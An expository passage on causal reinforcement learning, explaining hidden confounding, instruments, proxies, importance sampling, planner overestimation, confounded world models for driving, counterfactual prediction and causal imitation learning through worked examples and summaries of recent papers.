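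Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the best policy that uses intentions is never worse than the best one that ignores them, and that the two do equally well when there is no hidden confounding. It is less clear how often the advantage matters. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) objects that a computer program's interface defines its possible inputs, so its reasons are unlikely to be hidden from a learner with access to the program. That seems right for a robot whose owner keeps complete logs, but it doesn't apply to records of human decisions. In medicine, it is also often impossible or unethical to overrule a patient's or doctor's decision, as *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) points out.

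### What each remedy has to assume

A learner needs additional information or assumptions to get a definite answer from the ward's records. The table shows what several such additions would do, given enough data. The true effect of the drug is +20 points.

| Addition to the records | Effect on recovery, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None, reading the records as an experiment | −20 |
| None, using only the worst-case bounds | −60 to +40 |
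| Each patient's severity | +20 |
| Days on which the drug ran short | +30 for some severe cases, −44 to +36 for everyone |
| A nurse's guess at severity, used as if it were exact | −13 |
| The same guess, corrected for its error rate | +20 |
| Limits of 20% and 90% on any group's chance of recovery | −45 to +25 |
| An assumption that the drug harms nobody | 0 to +40 |

The most direct remedy is to record what the actor knew. With severity in the data, the adjustment formula averages 50% and 90% to get 70%, and 20% and 80% to get 50%. The learner has to assume that the record includes everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. Recording what the actor knew is easiest when the actor is a machine. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) describes robots that learn from the logs of other robots with better sensors. An engineer could keep the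 missing sensor readings in those logs. For human actors, recording the intention can be enough. If doctors in a trial recorded their preferred treatment for each patient before the random draw, the results would show how well the drug works in the patients they want to treat and in those they don't.

An instrument is a variable that changes the action but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose that chance delivery problems leave the ward short of the drug on some days, and the doctors then treat only 50% of severe cases and still 10% of mild ones. On ordinary days they treat 50% of patients, and 64% of all patients recover. On short days they treat 30%, and 58% of all patients recover. Treating 20 percentage points more patients therefore raises recovery by 6 points, or 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30 extra recoveries per extra patient treated.

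That figure is the effect on the patients whose treatment depended on the delivery, all of them severe cases. The deliveries reveal little about everyone else. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) combines an instrument with worst-case bounds by computing the bounds for each kind of day and keeping the tightest limits. The bounds on the rate without the drug narrow from [0.37, 0.87] to [0.41, 0.71], but the bounds on the rate with it don't change, and the average effect could still be positive or negative. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) recommends reporting both results, since the bounds alone would not show that the drug clearly helps one group. Both results assume that deliveries are unrelated to who falls ill, and that a shortage affects recovery only through the drug. If the ward also lacks nurses on shortage days, the estimate is wrong. The +30 figure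 also assumes that a shortage never causes a patient to get the drug.

A proxy is a recorded variable that reflects the hidden one imperfectly. For example, a nurse might tick "severe" or "mild" for each patient and be right 80% of the time, regardless of treatment and outcome. If the learner adjusts for the tick as though it were severity itself, it gets 57% recovery with the drug and 70% without, so the drug still wrongly appears to reduce recovery. If the learner knows the nurse's accuracy, it can work out the true counts. Of the 270 patients who recovered with the drug, the nurse ticked 189 as severe. If s is the true number of severe cases, then 0.8s + 0.2(270 − s) = 189, so s = 225, as in the first table. Repeating this for the other groups recovers the whole table. If the nurse had guessed at random, s would have cancelled out and the equation would have had no unique solution.

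Venkatesh and Malikopoulos extend this idea to sequences of decisions. Their method takes its proxies from the recorded states, actions and rewards, and requires certain matrices of probabilities to have inverses. This generalizes the requirement that the nurse does not guess at random. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, tested proxies on simulated dosing and pricing tasks in which hidden factors biased the actor's choices. The advantage over a standard method grew as the confounding got stronger. Because the researchers built the tasks themselves, the results show that the correction works when a suitable proxy exists, but not how often real records contain one.

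A learner without any of these can assume limits on how much the hidden variable matters. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) calculates bounds on the effect from the analyst's limits on the lowest and highest chance of the outcome in any hidden group. Limits of 0% and 100% give the worst-case bounds again. The true limits for the ward are 20% and 90%, and they narrow the effect only to between −45 and +25 points. No limits compatible with these records would exclude an effect of zero. Assuming that the drug never harms anyone rules out a negative effect, but it assumes what the learner wanted to find out. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the answer.

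Bounds on an action's effect can also guide choices when they don't establish whether the effect is positive or negative. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) trained a program to play Pong from the recorded games of an expert program. They masked part of the screen, including the opponent, so that only the expert could see it. The expert tended to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better in the records than they were. Two standard learners trained on these records never learned to play effectively. Li and colleagues changed the learning rule so that whenever the expert had taken a different action from the one being evaluated, the learner assumed the worst possible reward and the worst next state. Across twelve Atari games with masked screens, their program consistently beat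 the standard method.

This cautious rule guarantees a minimum score but not the best choice. On the ward, the lower bound on recovery is 27% with the drug and 37% without it, so the same rule leads to withholding the drug. The actual recovery rate is then 50%, which is above the guaranteed 37%, but it would have been 70% with the drug.

### Hidden confounding in learned world models

A world model trained on records learns what tended to follow each action under the behaviour policy. A planner then uses the model to compare actions that the original actor might have chosen for different reasons.

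Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, study language-model agents that work with linked services, such as payment and delivery. They prove that hidden confounding sets a minimum error for a model trained on observations. Let Y be the outcome, m its true average when somebody imposes an action, and f the prediction of the best possible observational model. The error Y − f is the sum of Y − m and m − f. When we square this sum and average over interventions, the cross term vanishes because Y − m averages to zero, which leaves the unavoidable variance of Y plus (m − f)². More observational data does not reduce (m − f)². On the ward, a model that predicts 0.54 for patients who receive the drug on somebody's orders has an expected squared error of 0.21 from chance plus 0.16², or about 0.026, from confounding.

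In a synthetic system, Song and Cai raised the strength of the hidden confounder from 0 to 1. The observational model's mean squared error under intervention rose from 0.043 to 16.309, while a causal model's stayed near 0.040. The causal model had the true graph from the start, so the experiment shows how much error confounding adds, but not that a learner could have avoided that error. The gap between the models grew from 1.259 to 4.764 as they predicted further ahead. It shrank by about half, from 0.254 to 0.132, when the recorded action became a better proxy for the hidden variable.

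The results with actual agents are harder to interpret. Song and Cai's method, which infers links between services from the logs, completed 54.9% of tasks in a retail test, compared with 33.3% for an agent with an observational world model. On household tasks, the figures were 49.6% and 37.3%. But an agent with no world model also beat the observational one on both tests, and an agent with the true causal graph did worse than the one that had to infer it. In a separate comparison, highlighting the current goal in the prompt raised the true-graph agent's success rate from 45% to 75%, so how the prompt presents information evidently accounts for a good part of these differences. The method also treats each executed action in the logs as roughly an intervention, which is safe only if whoever chose the action had no hidden reason for it.

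Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, remove the hidden reasons by changing how the data are generated. They save the complete state of a simulator, including its random numbers, and run it forward twice, once with an action and once with a reference action such as doing nothing. Only the action differs, so any difference between the runs is an effect of the action. A clinical trial can't make this comparison because it can't observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. Resani and Shi then train a world model to predict the difference between the two runs. The model predicts a compressed code for the next image instead of its pixels.

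In one of their tests, Resani and Shi used a synthetic system of four objects in a ring and three irrelevant variables. During training, a hidden context made the irrelevant variables correlate with the action, and they reversed this correlation in the test. A model that had to select the one variable through which the action entered the system chose an irrelevant one in every test case. After they trained it on which object differed first between paired runs and adjusted one other setting, it chose correctly in 99.95% of cases.

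In an image-based task where an agent pushes a block, paired training lowered the error in predicted effects by 28.4% compared with a control model that saw the same runs as separate examples. Both models had the same experimental data, so the gain came from comparing the runs.

A second task, in which a robot finger pushes a block, tests misleading correlations more directly. The training images contained a visual cue that correlated with the outcome, and the researchers later reversed that correlation. Pairing made the predicted effects about 66% less sensitive to the cue, but lowered their error by only 3.9% on average, and on only two of the three versions of the benchmark. When the researchers changed the block's mass and friction, the error fell by about 20%. Models trained this way from scratch were also about 50% worse at predicting what would happen next. Adding the paired training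 to a finished model avoided that loss of accuracy and still reduced error by about 13% under the changed physics.

The model in these experiments is a passive learner, since the researchers choose the actions and run the simulator. Few other records could supply the data it gets from them, because two real trials never start from exactly the same state or share the same random disturbances. Resani and Shi warn that differences between real trials would be noisy and possibly biased.

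## Actions that others rarely take

Suppose a warehouse keeps complete logs of its robots, including all the information their control program used to make each decision. Nothing that influenced the decisions is hidden, but the logs still show only what the program did. To estimate how well a new program would work, the owners have to use trips that the old one made. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, or off-policy learning when the aim is to find a better policy rather than only score a given one.

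### Reweighting the logs

Importance sampling gives extra weight to the logged trips that the new program would have been more likely to make. Suppose each trip involves ten choices between two aisles. The old program picked an aisle at random each time, and the new one has a fixed choice for each step. G is 1 if the robot delivers on time and 0 if it doesn't. Let b(a | s) be the probability that the old program takes action a in situation s, and π(a | s) the probability that the new one does. The weight of a logged trip is

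w = π(a₁ | s₁)/b(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂)/b(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(a₁₀ | s₁₀)/b(a₁₀ | s₁₀)

and the estimated success rate of the new program is the average of w × G over the n logged trips:

V = (1/n) × Σ wᵢGᵢ

The probability of a whole trip is the probability of the program's choices multiplied by the probability of the warehouse's responses to them. The responses follow the same rules under either program, so they cancel when we divide the new program's trip probability by the old one's, leaving w. Averaging w × G over the old program's trips therefore gives Σ P_old × (P_new / P_old) × G = Σ P_new × G, which is the new program's success rate. The estimate is right on average without any model of the warehouse, but the analyst must know b, and b must be above zero wherever π is, a condition called coverage.

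However, the estimate has high variance. The old program matches the new one half the time at each step, so one trip in 1,024 matches over ten steps. That trip has a weight of 1,024 and the others have a weight of zero, so only about ten of 10,000 logged trips contribute to the estimate. If the new program would succeed half the time, the standard error is about 0.23, compared with 0.005 for 10,000 trips by the new program itself. Getting the same precision from the logs would take more than 20 million trips. With only 1,000 trips, there is a 38% chance that none match, in which case the estimate is zero.

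Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n lowers the error to about 0.16, but it can't add any matching trips. Over twenty steps, only about one trip in a million would match. The method works much better for small changes. If the old program had made the new program's choice 90% of the time, 35% of trips would match, each with a weight of only 2.9. If the old program had never made one of the new program's ten choices, no trip would match and the estimate would be zero however good the new program was.

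### Why a planner finds the model's mistakes

The alternative is to train a model that predicts the next situation from the current situation and the action, then run the new program inside the model. This makes far better use of the logs, because about 5,000 of the 10,000 trips show what follows the new program's choice at any given step. If the result depends only on where the robot is, and not on how it got there, the model can combine pieces of different trips into a complete one. The logs then have to cover each action in each situation, which takes much less data than covering each sequence of actions.

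A neural network trained on logs of other agents' actions still produces predictions for actions that the logs don't contain, and nothing in those predictions marks them as guesses. This matters most when a planner picks the action with the highest predicted value from many candidates. Suppose ten manoeuvres are all worth 10, and the model's estimate for each is independently 8 or 12 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but there is only a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten are 8. Otherwise, the planner picks a manoeuvre with a predicted value of 12 and gets 10.

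*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, states the problem in general terms. Let J be the predicted value of an action, J* its true value, and e = J − J* the model's error. The planner chooses the action â with the highest J, and the best action a* is the one with the highest J*.

1. Because the planner preferred â, J(â) is at least J(a*).
2. Writing each J as J* + e and rearranging gives J*(a*) − J*(â) ≤ e(â) − e(a*). The left side is the regret from choosing â.
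3. If the model's error averages zero for every fixed action, then e(a*) averages zero. The average error of the chosen action is therefore at least as large as the average regret, which can't be negative.

So an unbiased model still overestimates the value of the action that the planner selects. The second step also shows that the regret depends only on the errors at the chosen action and the best action. If either is rare in the logs, a model can be accurate across nearly all of them and still lead the planner to choose badly.

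A model's errors tend to be largest for rare actions, and the planner favours the actions whose value the model overestimates. Suppose a familiar manoeuvre is worth 10, which the model predicts exactly. An unfamiliar one is worth 6, but the model is equally likely to estimate it at 0 or 12. Half the time the planner picks the unfamiliar manoeuvre and loses 4. The usual remedy is pessimism, which subtracts a penalty from the predicted value of actions that the data cover poorly. A penalty of 6 would keep the planner from ever choosing the unfamiliar manoeuvre. But if that manoeuvre were really worth 17, and the estimate were 11 or 23, the planner would always choose it without the penalty and only half the time with it. Qu and colleagues point out that pessimism gives up any improvement that lies beyond the data.

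### Models that ignore the action

A model can fit its training data perfectly without learning what actions do. Suppose every driver in a set of logs brakes at red lights. A model that predicts the car will stop at every red light, regardless of the action it is given as input, makes no errors on those logs. But it will also predict that the car stops when a planner uses it to simulate accelerating.

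*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model trained only on an expert's actions can fit its data perfectly while ignoring the action. Let T*(z, a) be the true next state after action a in state z, and suppose that the expert always takes the action π(z). Every training example then has the form (z, π(z)), so training constrains the model's predictions only for those pairs. The predictor T(z, a) = T*(z, π(z)) has zero training error, but it predicts the result of the expert's action whatever a is. If two actions have different effects in the same state, this predictor must be wrong about at least one of them, and the expert's records contain no example that would reveal the error. Real experts vary their actions a little, so models usually get some information about other actions.

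To see how much this matters in practice, Nam and colleagues trained models on one task and tested them on others that use the same physics. In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. The expert heads for the block whenever it is far away. In Avoid-T, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block. Nothing in Avoid-T is new by itself: statistical checks confirmed that the positions and the movements all occur in the Push-T data. What the data lack is many of the combinations, such as being far from the block and moving away from it. In a harder variant, Stack-T, the agent has to push the block onto the target the wrong way round. A planner used each model to choose actions, with these rates of success:

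| Model | What it predicts | Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | A learned code for the image | 84.7% | 27.3% | 46.0% |
| Sensorimotor World Model | A learned code that preserves information about the action | 84.7% | 85.3% | 32.0% |
| DINO-WM | Features from a fixed image model | 74.0% | 11.3% | 40.7% |
| DriftWorld | Pixels | 43.3% | 0% | 19.3% |
| IRASim | Compressed video frames | 5.3% | 0% | 4.0% |
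| Three predictors with access to true positions | Positions and angles | 89.3–92.7% | 99.3–100% | 54.0–70.7% |

Avoid-T should be the easier task because it requires no pushing, and it was easier for the predictors that received the true positions. But four of the five image-based models did worse on it, most of them far worse. Part of their trouble must therefore come from reading unfamiliar images, and not only from predicting the effects of actions. The exception, the Sensorimotor World Model, is also trained to recover the action from two successive states, which discourages it from discarding information about what the action changed.

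That extra goal did not help with Stack-T, where even the predictors with true positions did much worse than on Push-T. One predictor's error rose about 476-fold on Stack-T, though from a very low starting point, compared with 1.2-fold on Avoid-T. Free movement follows much the same rule everywhere, while the result of a push depends on exactly where and at what angle the agent touches the block.

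Nam and colleagues also looked for signs of the shortcut directly. They held a state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others, and measured how much the prediction changed. The prediction changed less in regions where the expert nearly always did the same thing, such as far from the block in Push-T. We would expect this low sensitivity from a model that has partly learned the expert's habits instead of the effects of actions, though it doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong.

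Low prediction error is also weak evidence that a model can plan well. In a navigation task with two rooms, DriftWorld's error on a new kind of route was about 1% of its error on the original task, yet its planning success dropped from 90% to 73%. The error measures how well a model predicts the actions in the test records, but a planner also needs to know about the alternatives it rejects.

A learner doesn't need to see every combination. Nam and colleagues prove that a model can handle new combinations if each variable depends on only a few others, the model has learned those dependencies correctly, and the data cover the inputs to each dependency. For example, when the agent isn't touching the block, the agent's next position depends on its current position and movement, not on the block's angle. Learning the right dependencies, which the theorem assumes has already happened, is the difficult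 part when the expert's habits provide an easier way to fit the data.

### Crashes missing from driving logs

Careful drivers make this problem worse because when a dangerous situation appears in a driving log, the recording nearly always shows how the people involved escaped. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), by a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, calls this survivorship bias.

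The team took dashcam footage of 100 real accidents involving the car with the camera. It gave each model one frame from shortly before the impact and the path the car actually took, but no information about how anyone else would move. The model then generated a short video of what came next. Reviewers who did not know which model had made a video judged whether it showed a collision. The team also ran the models on 50 accident-free clips from the same collection and 100 from nuScenes, a dataset of routine driving.

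| Model | Collisions predicted 0.5 seconds before impact | False alarms, same collection | False alarms, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% | 1% at most |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | 1% at most |
| Corrected model | 86% | 8% | 1% at most |

A single frame may not show that an accident is coming two seconds beforehand, but it usually does half a second beforehand, as the corrected model's 86% suggests. Vista and GEM most often avoided the collision by making the camera car leave its given path, for instance by braking. As in the red-light example, the models replaced the stated action with the habitual one. In other videos, the scene froze, or the two vehicles moved at the same speed so that the gap never closed. These three patterns accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes. In most of the rest, the other vehicle swerved or disappeared. In one real accident, a van crossed in front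 of the car; the van vanished in Vista's video, and the car stopped in GEM's.

The corrected model learned from 7,700 clips of routine driving and 7,939 clips from accident videos, of which 6,194 show a crash. Its training also put extra weight on the parts of the image that contain other road users. Other people's accidents supplied the missing outcomes, so the model never had to cause a crash itself. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those accidents, because the models were also built differently and this one had trained on other footage from the collection that supplied the tests. But the corrected model raised only four false alarms in 50 clips, far fewer than it would have if it had simply learned to predict a crash whenever footage looks like a dashcam accident video.

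If one driving situation in 10,000 is about to end in a crash, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces more than 100 false warnings for every correct one. This is less of a problem for a planner than for a warning light, because a planner compares the predictions for several paths, and a false alarm does no harm if it affects them all equally.

The corrected model helped choose between paths. In 200 difficult scenes, two driving programs each proposed a path, and only one of the paths was good. The average score was 0.637 when Vista's predictions were used to choose and 0.783 when the corrected model's were used. Perfect choices would have scored 0.959. In a field test with a real van and a pedestrian dummy, the team compared the models' choices with a human driver's at 60 moments. Before the dummy started to cross, Vista's choices matched the driver's every time and the corrected model's matched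 90% of the time. Once the dummy was crossing, the corrected model chose to brake every time and Vista only 30% of the time. The human had to do all the driving because the corrected model takes about 23 seconds to generate one short video.

### What would have happened in this episode

Sometimes the information a model needs isn't in the frame. Suppose a car approaches a junction at a constant speed and a red car pulls out of a side street. Investigators later want to know what would have happened if the first car had accelerated. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that driving world models answer a different question.

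Let H be the video up to the junction, a′ the alternative action and F the video of what happened next. If the recorded drivers had no hidden reasons for their actions, a world model given H and a′ predicts P(Y | H, do(a′)), which is what would happen if a car in this kind of situation accelerated. The investigators want P(Y(a′) | H, F), the outcome under a′ in the same episode in which the red car pulled out. In Pearl's hierarchy, the first quantity belongs to doing and the second to imagining. If a car emerges from that side street once in every hundred approaches, good predictions of the first quantity include the red car 1% of the time, while good answers for the investigators include it nearly every time.

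Answering the investigators' question takes three steps. The first, abduction, uses H and F to infer the state of the world in that episode, including the hidden red car. The second replaces the driver's action with a′, and the third predicts what follows. Zhang and colleagues tested two models on 186 cases in the driving simulator CARLA, where they could rerun the same episode with a different action and record the true answer. They also recorded a run without the event, such as the red car's appearance. A prediction scores 0 on their scale if it resembles the run without the event and 1 if it matches the true answer.

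Given only H and a′, the models scored between 0.24 and 0.38, depending on the model and the similarity measure. The researchers then added the recorded continuation, F. They estimated how far away each pixel in F was, worked out where it would appear from the car's new position, and had the unchanged model fill in the parts that the original camera never saw. Scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. Nearly all of the gain came from moving the recorded pixels, since the resulting images scored 0.65 to 0.68 before the model filled in the rest.

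A larger training set could not have produced this gain. More driving logs would improve a model's estimate of how often cars emerge from side streets, but only the record of this episode shows that one did. A planner can't use the method, though, because F hasn't happened yet when it has to decide. The tests also covered just one second after the action changed, and the other vehicles followed fixed scripts. Over a longer period, the driver of the red car might see the first car speed up and decide to wait. To predict that, a model would again need records of how drivers respond to a car that accelerates into a junction.

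### Learning from staged failures

Few people would provide such records on a public road, so some researchers produce them in simulators. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) added 88,000 clips from the CARLA simulator to about four million clips of real driving. A competent program drove in some of the simulated clips. In the others, a program chose its steering and speed at random, which led to crashes and driving off the road. These random choices are exogenous interventions, and they also fill gaps in coverage.

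The simulated clips made up about 2% of the total, but they improved predictions on real roads. In tests on Waymo footage, the average mismatch between the path the researchers specified and the path in the generated video was 0.86 with the simulated clips and 1.18 without them. Vista's was 1.89. Real footage scored 0.58, so the simulated clips removed about half of the error above that level. The paths in this test were ones human drivers had taken. For dangerous paths, the evidence comes from people who compared the videos and preferred ReSim's for both realism and accuracy in following the path.

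The benefit for decisions was smaller. Yang and colleagues picked 300 scenes in which one of two driving programs failed and the other succeeded, and used ReSim's predictions to choose between the programs. Each program scored about 47 out of 100 on its own. Choosing with ReSim raised the score to 69.7 when it was trained without the simulated clips and to 74.1 when it was trained with them. Perfect choices would have scored 94.2, so the simulated clips closed less than a fifth of the remaining gap.

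Random steering produces many failures, but not necessarily those a planner is likely to run into. Qu and colleagues' system, SAFER, learns from more realistic ones. They ran 13 half-trained driving programs in the CARLA simulator, often with noise added to the controls. They also had an expert program make deliberate mistakes, such as braking late, but only when it could still stop in time. At every step, the expert program supplied the action it would have taken instead. This produced about 613 hours of driving with 30,566 collisions. From these records, SAFER's world model learned to predict the next 1.6 seconds, including the probability of a collision. SAFER's planner compares 135 candidate manoeuvres at a time.

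Qu and colleagues then let SAFER drive for 27.8 simulated hours and retrained parts of the model on the results, so from then on it was no longer a passive learner. They compared successive versions on 76 routes to see how each addition changed the driving score. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic offences.

| Version | Driving score | Collisions with vehicles, per 100 km | Collisions with pedestrians, per 100 km |
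|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the expert | 0.647 | 27.9 | 19.5 |
| Planning with the world model | 0.620 | 31.7 | 20.6 |
| The same, with a penalty for predicted collisions | 0.702 | 28.3 | 12.7 |
| The same, after learning from its own driving | 0.768 | 20.6 | 8.8 |
| Retrained with more staged failures, then its own driving again | 0.801 | 16.0 | 5.5 |

Planning with the world model was no better than imitating the expert until the researchers added the collision penalty, which came entirely from other drivers' failures. The penalty raised scores by 0.08, about as much as SAFER's own driving did (0.07). The gain from its own driving appeared in the towns where SAFER had practised, but not in two towns where it hadn't.

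The remaining collisions show why a planner's own experience is hard to replace. When Qu and colleagues replayed other drivers' crashes from the staged records, the model gave a collision a probability above one half in 95–97% of cases from one second before impact, and it raised no false alarms in 4,500 checks on safe driving. In the final system's own crashes, it did so in only 4% of those with vehicles and 5% of those with pedestrians. Some drop is inevitable because the model was trained on the replayed crashes, but most of it is probably a selection effect. The planner rejects manoeuvres that the model rates as dangerous, so the crashes that still happen are mainly the ones the model failed to predict.

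A learner can still drive well without having crashed itself. Qu and colleagues also trained DreamerV3, an established method that trains a controller inside a learned world model, on the same staged records without any practice of its own. It scored 0.82 in CARLA, statistically level with SAFER's 0.80, and hit fewer pedestrians. Three other methods scored between 0.43 and 0.73 with the same records, so good coverage is not enough without a method that can exploit it. In another simulator, MetaDrive, DreamerV3 crashed about as often as SAFER in ordinary traffic (19.4% of trips against 18.6%). When an opponent steered into the car's expected path, DreamerV3 crashed in 44.3% of trips and SAFER in 31.4%. The systems differ in too many ways to attribute that gap to practice alone.

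Other people's failures can evidently make up for most of what careful driving leaves out, as long as someone stages the right ones. Qu and colleagues analysed 21,287 recorded collisions, but only 2,896 involved a pedestrian, and the model was worse at predicting those. They then added 6.5 million steps of driving to the records, some with pedestrians who stepped into the road. After retraining and another round of practice, SAFER's collisions with pedestrians fell from 8.8 to 5.5 per 100 km. A passive learner could use the extra records too, because the researchers found the gap by studying the existing ones. If they had found it by watching SAFER crash, and had then trained SAFER on those crashes, it would have been learning from its own actions.

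## Learning from an actor's choices

A driving log records both the manoeuvre the driver chose and what happened next, and the choice itself is informative. A driver who brakes at a crossing that looks empty on the recording has probably seen something the camera missed. A learner can copy such choices without working out what they achieve, or it can try to infer what the actor knows about the world.

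The standard way to copy an actor is behaviour cloning, which means training a model to predict the actor's next action and then letting it take that action. The model doesn't have to represent what would follow from the actions the actor rejected, but it must capture what causes the actor's choices. Records can leave those causes as uncertain as any others.

### Copying the wrong cause

In 2019, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described a problem they called causal confusion. In their example, a car's dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. One model learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard masked. The first model has more information but drives worse, because it learns to brake when the light is on instead of when there is a pedestrian in the road.

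Suppose a driving log has 1,000 frames. The driver stops for pedestrians ten times, for ten frames each, and the brake light shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" fails only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it predicts 98% of the driver's actions. A model that looks for pedestrians but misreads 3% of the frames predicts only 97%. But a car that follows the light rule never brakes, because the light is off when it sets off and comes on only after the car brakes.

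The images in this log show the pedestrians, so the model has every input it needs, but the log doesn't settle whether the pedestrian or the light makes the driver brake. P(brake | light on) is 90%, but P(brake | do(light on)) is only 10%, the driver's usual rate, because the driver ignores the light. Records of somebody else's intervention could settle it. If some of the logs came from cars with a dead bulb, drivers in those cars would brake with the light off, and a rule of braking when the light is on would miss every one of those stops. De Haan and colleagues' solution was to let the learner question the expert or try out its driving, but a learner that has only the logs can do neither.

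### Imitating an expert who sees more

Copying can also fail because the actor's reasons are missing from the records. On the ward where doctors noticed how ill patients were but didn't write it down, half the patients received the drug, and most of those were severe cases. Of all the patients on the ward, 64% recovered. A model trained on those records to copy the doctors would give the drug to half the patients at random, and only 60% would recover.

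Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when an imitator can match an expert who sees more than it does. In their example, a drone films a highway from above. X is a driver's acceleration, and Z is the positions and speeds that the drone records. L is the tail light of the car in front, which the driver can see but the drone can't. Y is how well the driver does, which nobody records.

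In an extreme version, every variable is 0 or 1, and Z and L agree half the time whatever the value of Z. The driver always takes the right action, which is 1 when Z and L agree and 0 when they differ. In the drone's records, the driver seems to act at random, since half the actions are 1 for either value of Z. A model that reproduces these frequencies perfectly is right only half the time, and no other rule based on Z would do better.

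The general test uses the causal graph:

1. Delete the arrows that leave X. Any path that still connects X and Y is a way for them to be related other than through the effect of the action.
2. Look for a set of variables that the imitator can see, that X doesn't influence, and that blocks all the remaining paths.
3. If there is such a set, copy how often the expert takes each action for each combination of its values.

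The highway graph fails this test. L has an arrow into X because the driver reacts to the tail light, and an arrow into Y because the best reaction depends on the light. The path X←L→Y remains after the first step, and the imitator can't see L. If the light made the driver react but had no direct effect on how well things went, there would be no arrow from L to Y. Every remaining path would then run through Z, so the graph would pass and the drone's records would be good enough to copy from. Zhang and colleagues proved that if a graph passes, the imitator does as well as the expert in every model with that graph, and if it fails, there is at least one model in which no policy available to the imitator does.

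The proof that a passing graph is enough is short. The expert's average outcome is

E(Y) = Σ P(z) × P(x | z) × E(Y | x, z)

and the average outcome of an imitator with the policy π is

E(Y | do(π)) = Σ P(z) × π(x | z) × E(Y | do(x), z)

When Z blocks the remaining paths, E(Y | x, z) equals E(Y | do(x), z). Copying makes π(x | z) equal to P(x | z), so the two sums agree term by term, whatever the expected outcomes are.

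The imitator therefore doesn't need to know those expected outcomes. Suppose a baker uses one recipe on 70% of days and another on 30%, chosen without regard to anything else. If nobody records whether the customers like the bread, the recipe's effect on them isn't identifiable. An apprentice who uses the two recipes in the same proportions will still please the customers as often as the baker does, but can't find out which recipe is better and use it every day.

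Conversely, a learner can sometimes identify an action's effect but still be unable to match an expert's performance. In another of Zhang and colleagues' graphs, a hidden variable influences both the action and the outcome, but the action affects the outcome only through an intermediate step that the records include. The learner can therefore identify the action's effect using Pearl's front-door criterion. Yet in one model with this graph, the expert always succeeds, while an imitator that can't see the hidden variable succeeds half the time whatever it does.

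### Noise that the expert can't see either

Sometimes the expert, like the learner, didn't know everything that shaped a recorded action. For example, the people who set an airline's profit margins know about holidays and coming events, which the data may omit. But the fares also reflect operating costs such as fuel, which these experts don't know when they choose the margin. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, argue that an imitator should respond to the holidays and events as far as it can infer them, but should not learn the effects of fuel costs as part of the experts' policy.

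Suppose the experts' rule is to carry over half of last week's deviation from the average fare, so if last week's fare was £10 above average, they aim for £5 above average this week. Fuel costs account for half the variance in last week's fare, and the same costs raise this week's fare pound for pound. A model trained to predict this week's fare from last week's will then carry over the full £10, because it treats the £5 due to persistent fuel costs as part of the experts' decision.

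Shao and colleagues solve this by using older records as an instrument, in the role that chance delivery problems played on the ward. They assume that the noise lasts no longer than a known number of time steps, so records older than that are unrelated to the current noise. In weeks for which these records predict that last week's fare would be £10 above average, fuel costs are normal on average. This week's fare therefore averages £5 above normal, which matches the experts' rule. In the full method, one model learns to predict recent events and actions from the older records, and a neural network then learns a policy that fits those predictions.

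The policy takes the whole history as input, so it can infer something about the season. For example, a run of high fares may point to a holiday. The target is the average of what the experts would do given that history, which is the closest an imitator can get without seeing the calendar. Shao and colleagues also assume that the noise adds to the intended action. If the noise lasts longer, the learner has to use older records, which predict the present less well and so make the instrument weaker. The method did better than earlier causal imitation methods in simulated tasks, including robot control.

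### Predicting the future before choosing the action

Some robot controllers first predict what will happen next, for instance by generating a short video, and then infer which action goes with that future. Yu calls these world-action models and proves that if they learn only from demonstrations, their ideal target is the same as that of behaviour cloning, even though they look like planners.

Let h be the history up to the present, y a future and a an action. The model draws a future with probability p(y | h) and then an action with probability p(a | h, y). The overall probability of an action is

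Σ p(y | h) × p(a | h, y) = Σ p(a, y | h) = p(a | h), summed over the futures y

which is how often the demonstrator took that action after that history.

For example, suppose a demonstrator steered a warehouse robot left at a junction 80% of the time and right 20% of the time. Half of the left turns led to an on-time delivery, and all of the right turns did. The model predicts an on-time delivery with probability 0.6 and a late one with probability 0.4. In the records, two-thirds of the on-time deliveries and all of the late ones followed a left turn. The model therefore turns left with probability 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, just as the demonstrator did. Whenever it predicts a late delivery, it turns left, which is the only turn that can cause one.

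Restricting the model to futures in which the delivery is on time would raise the share of on-time deliveries only from 60% to 67%. The model would still turn left two times in three, because the demonstrator turned left so often. A planner that compared the two turns would always go right and never be late.

The trained model contains the probabilities such a planner needs. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an on-time delivery is 0.6 × 1/3 ÷ 0.2 = 1 after a right turn and 0.6 × 2/3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 after a left turn. These probabilities describe the effects of turning if the demonstrator had no hidden reasons for its choices and the records cover both turns. Whether the system imitates or plans then depends on how its engineers use the model.

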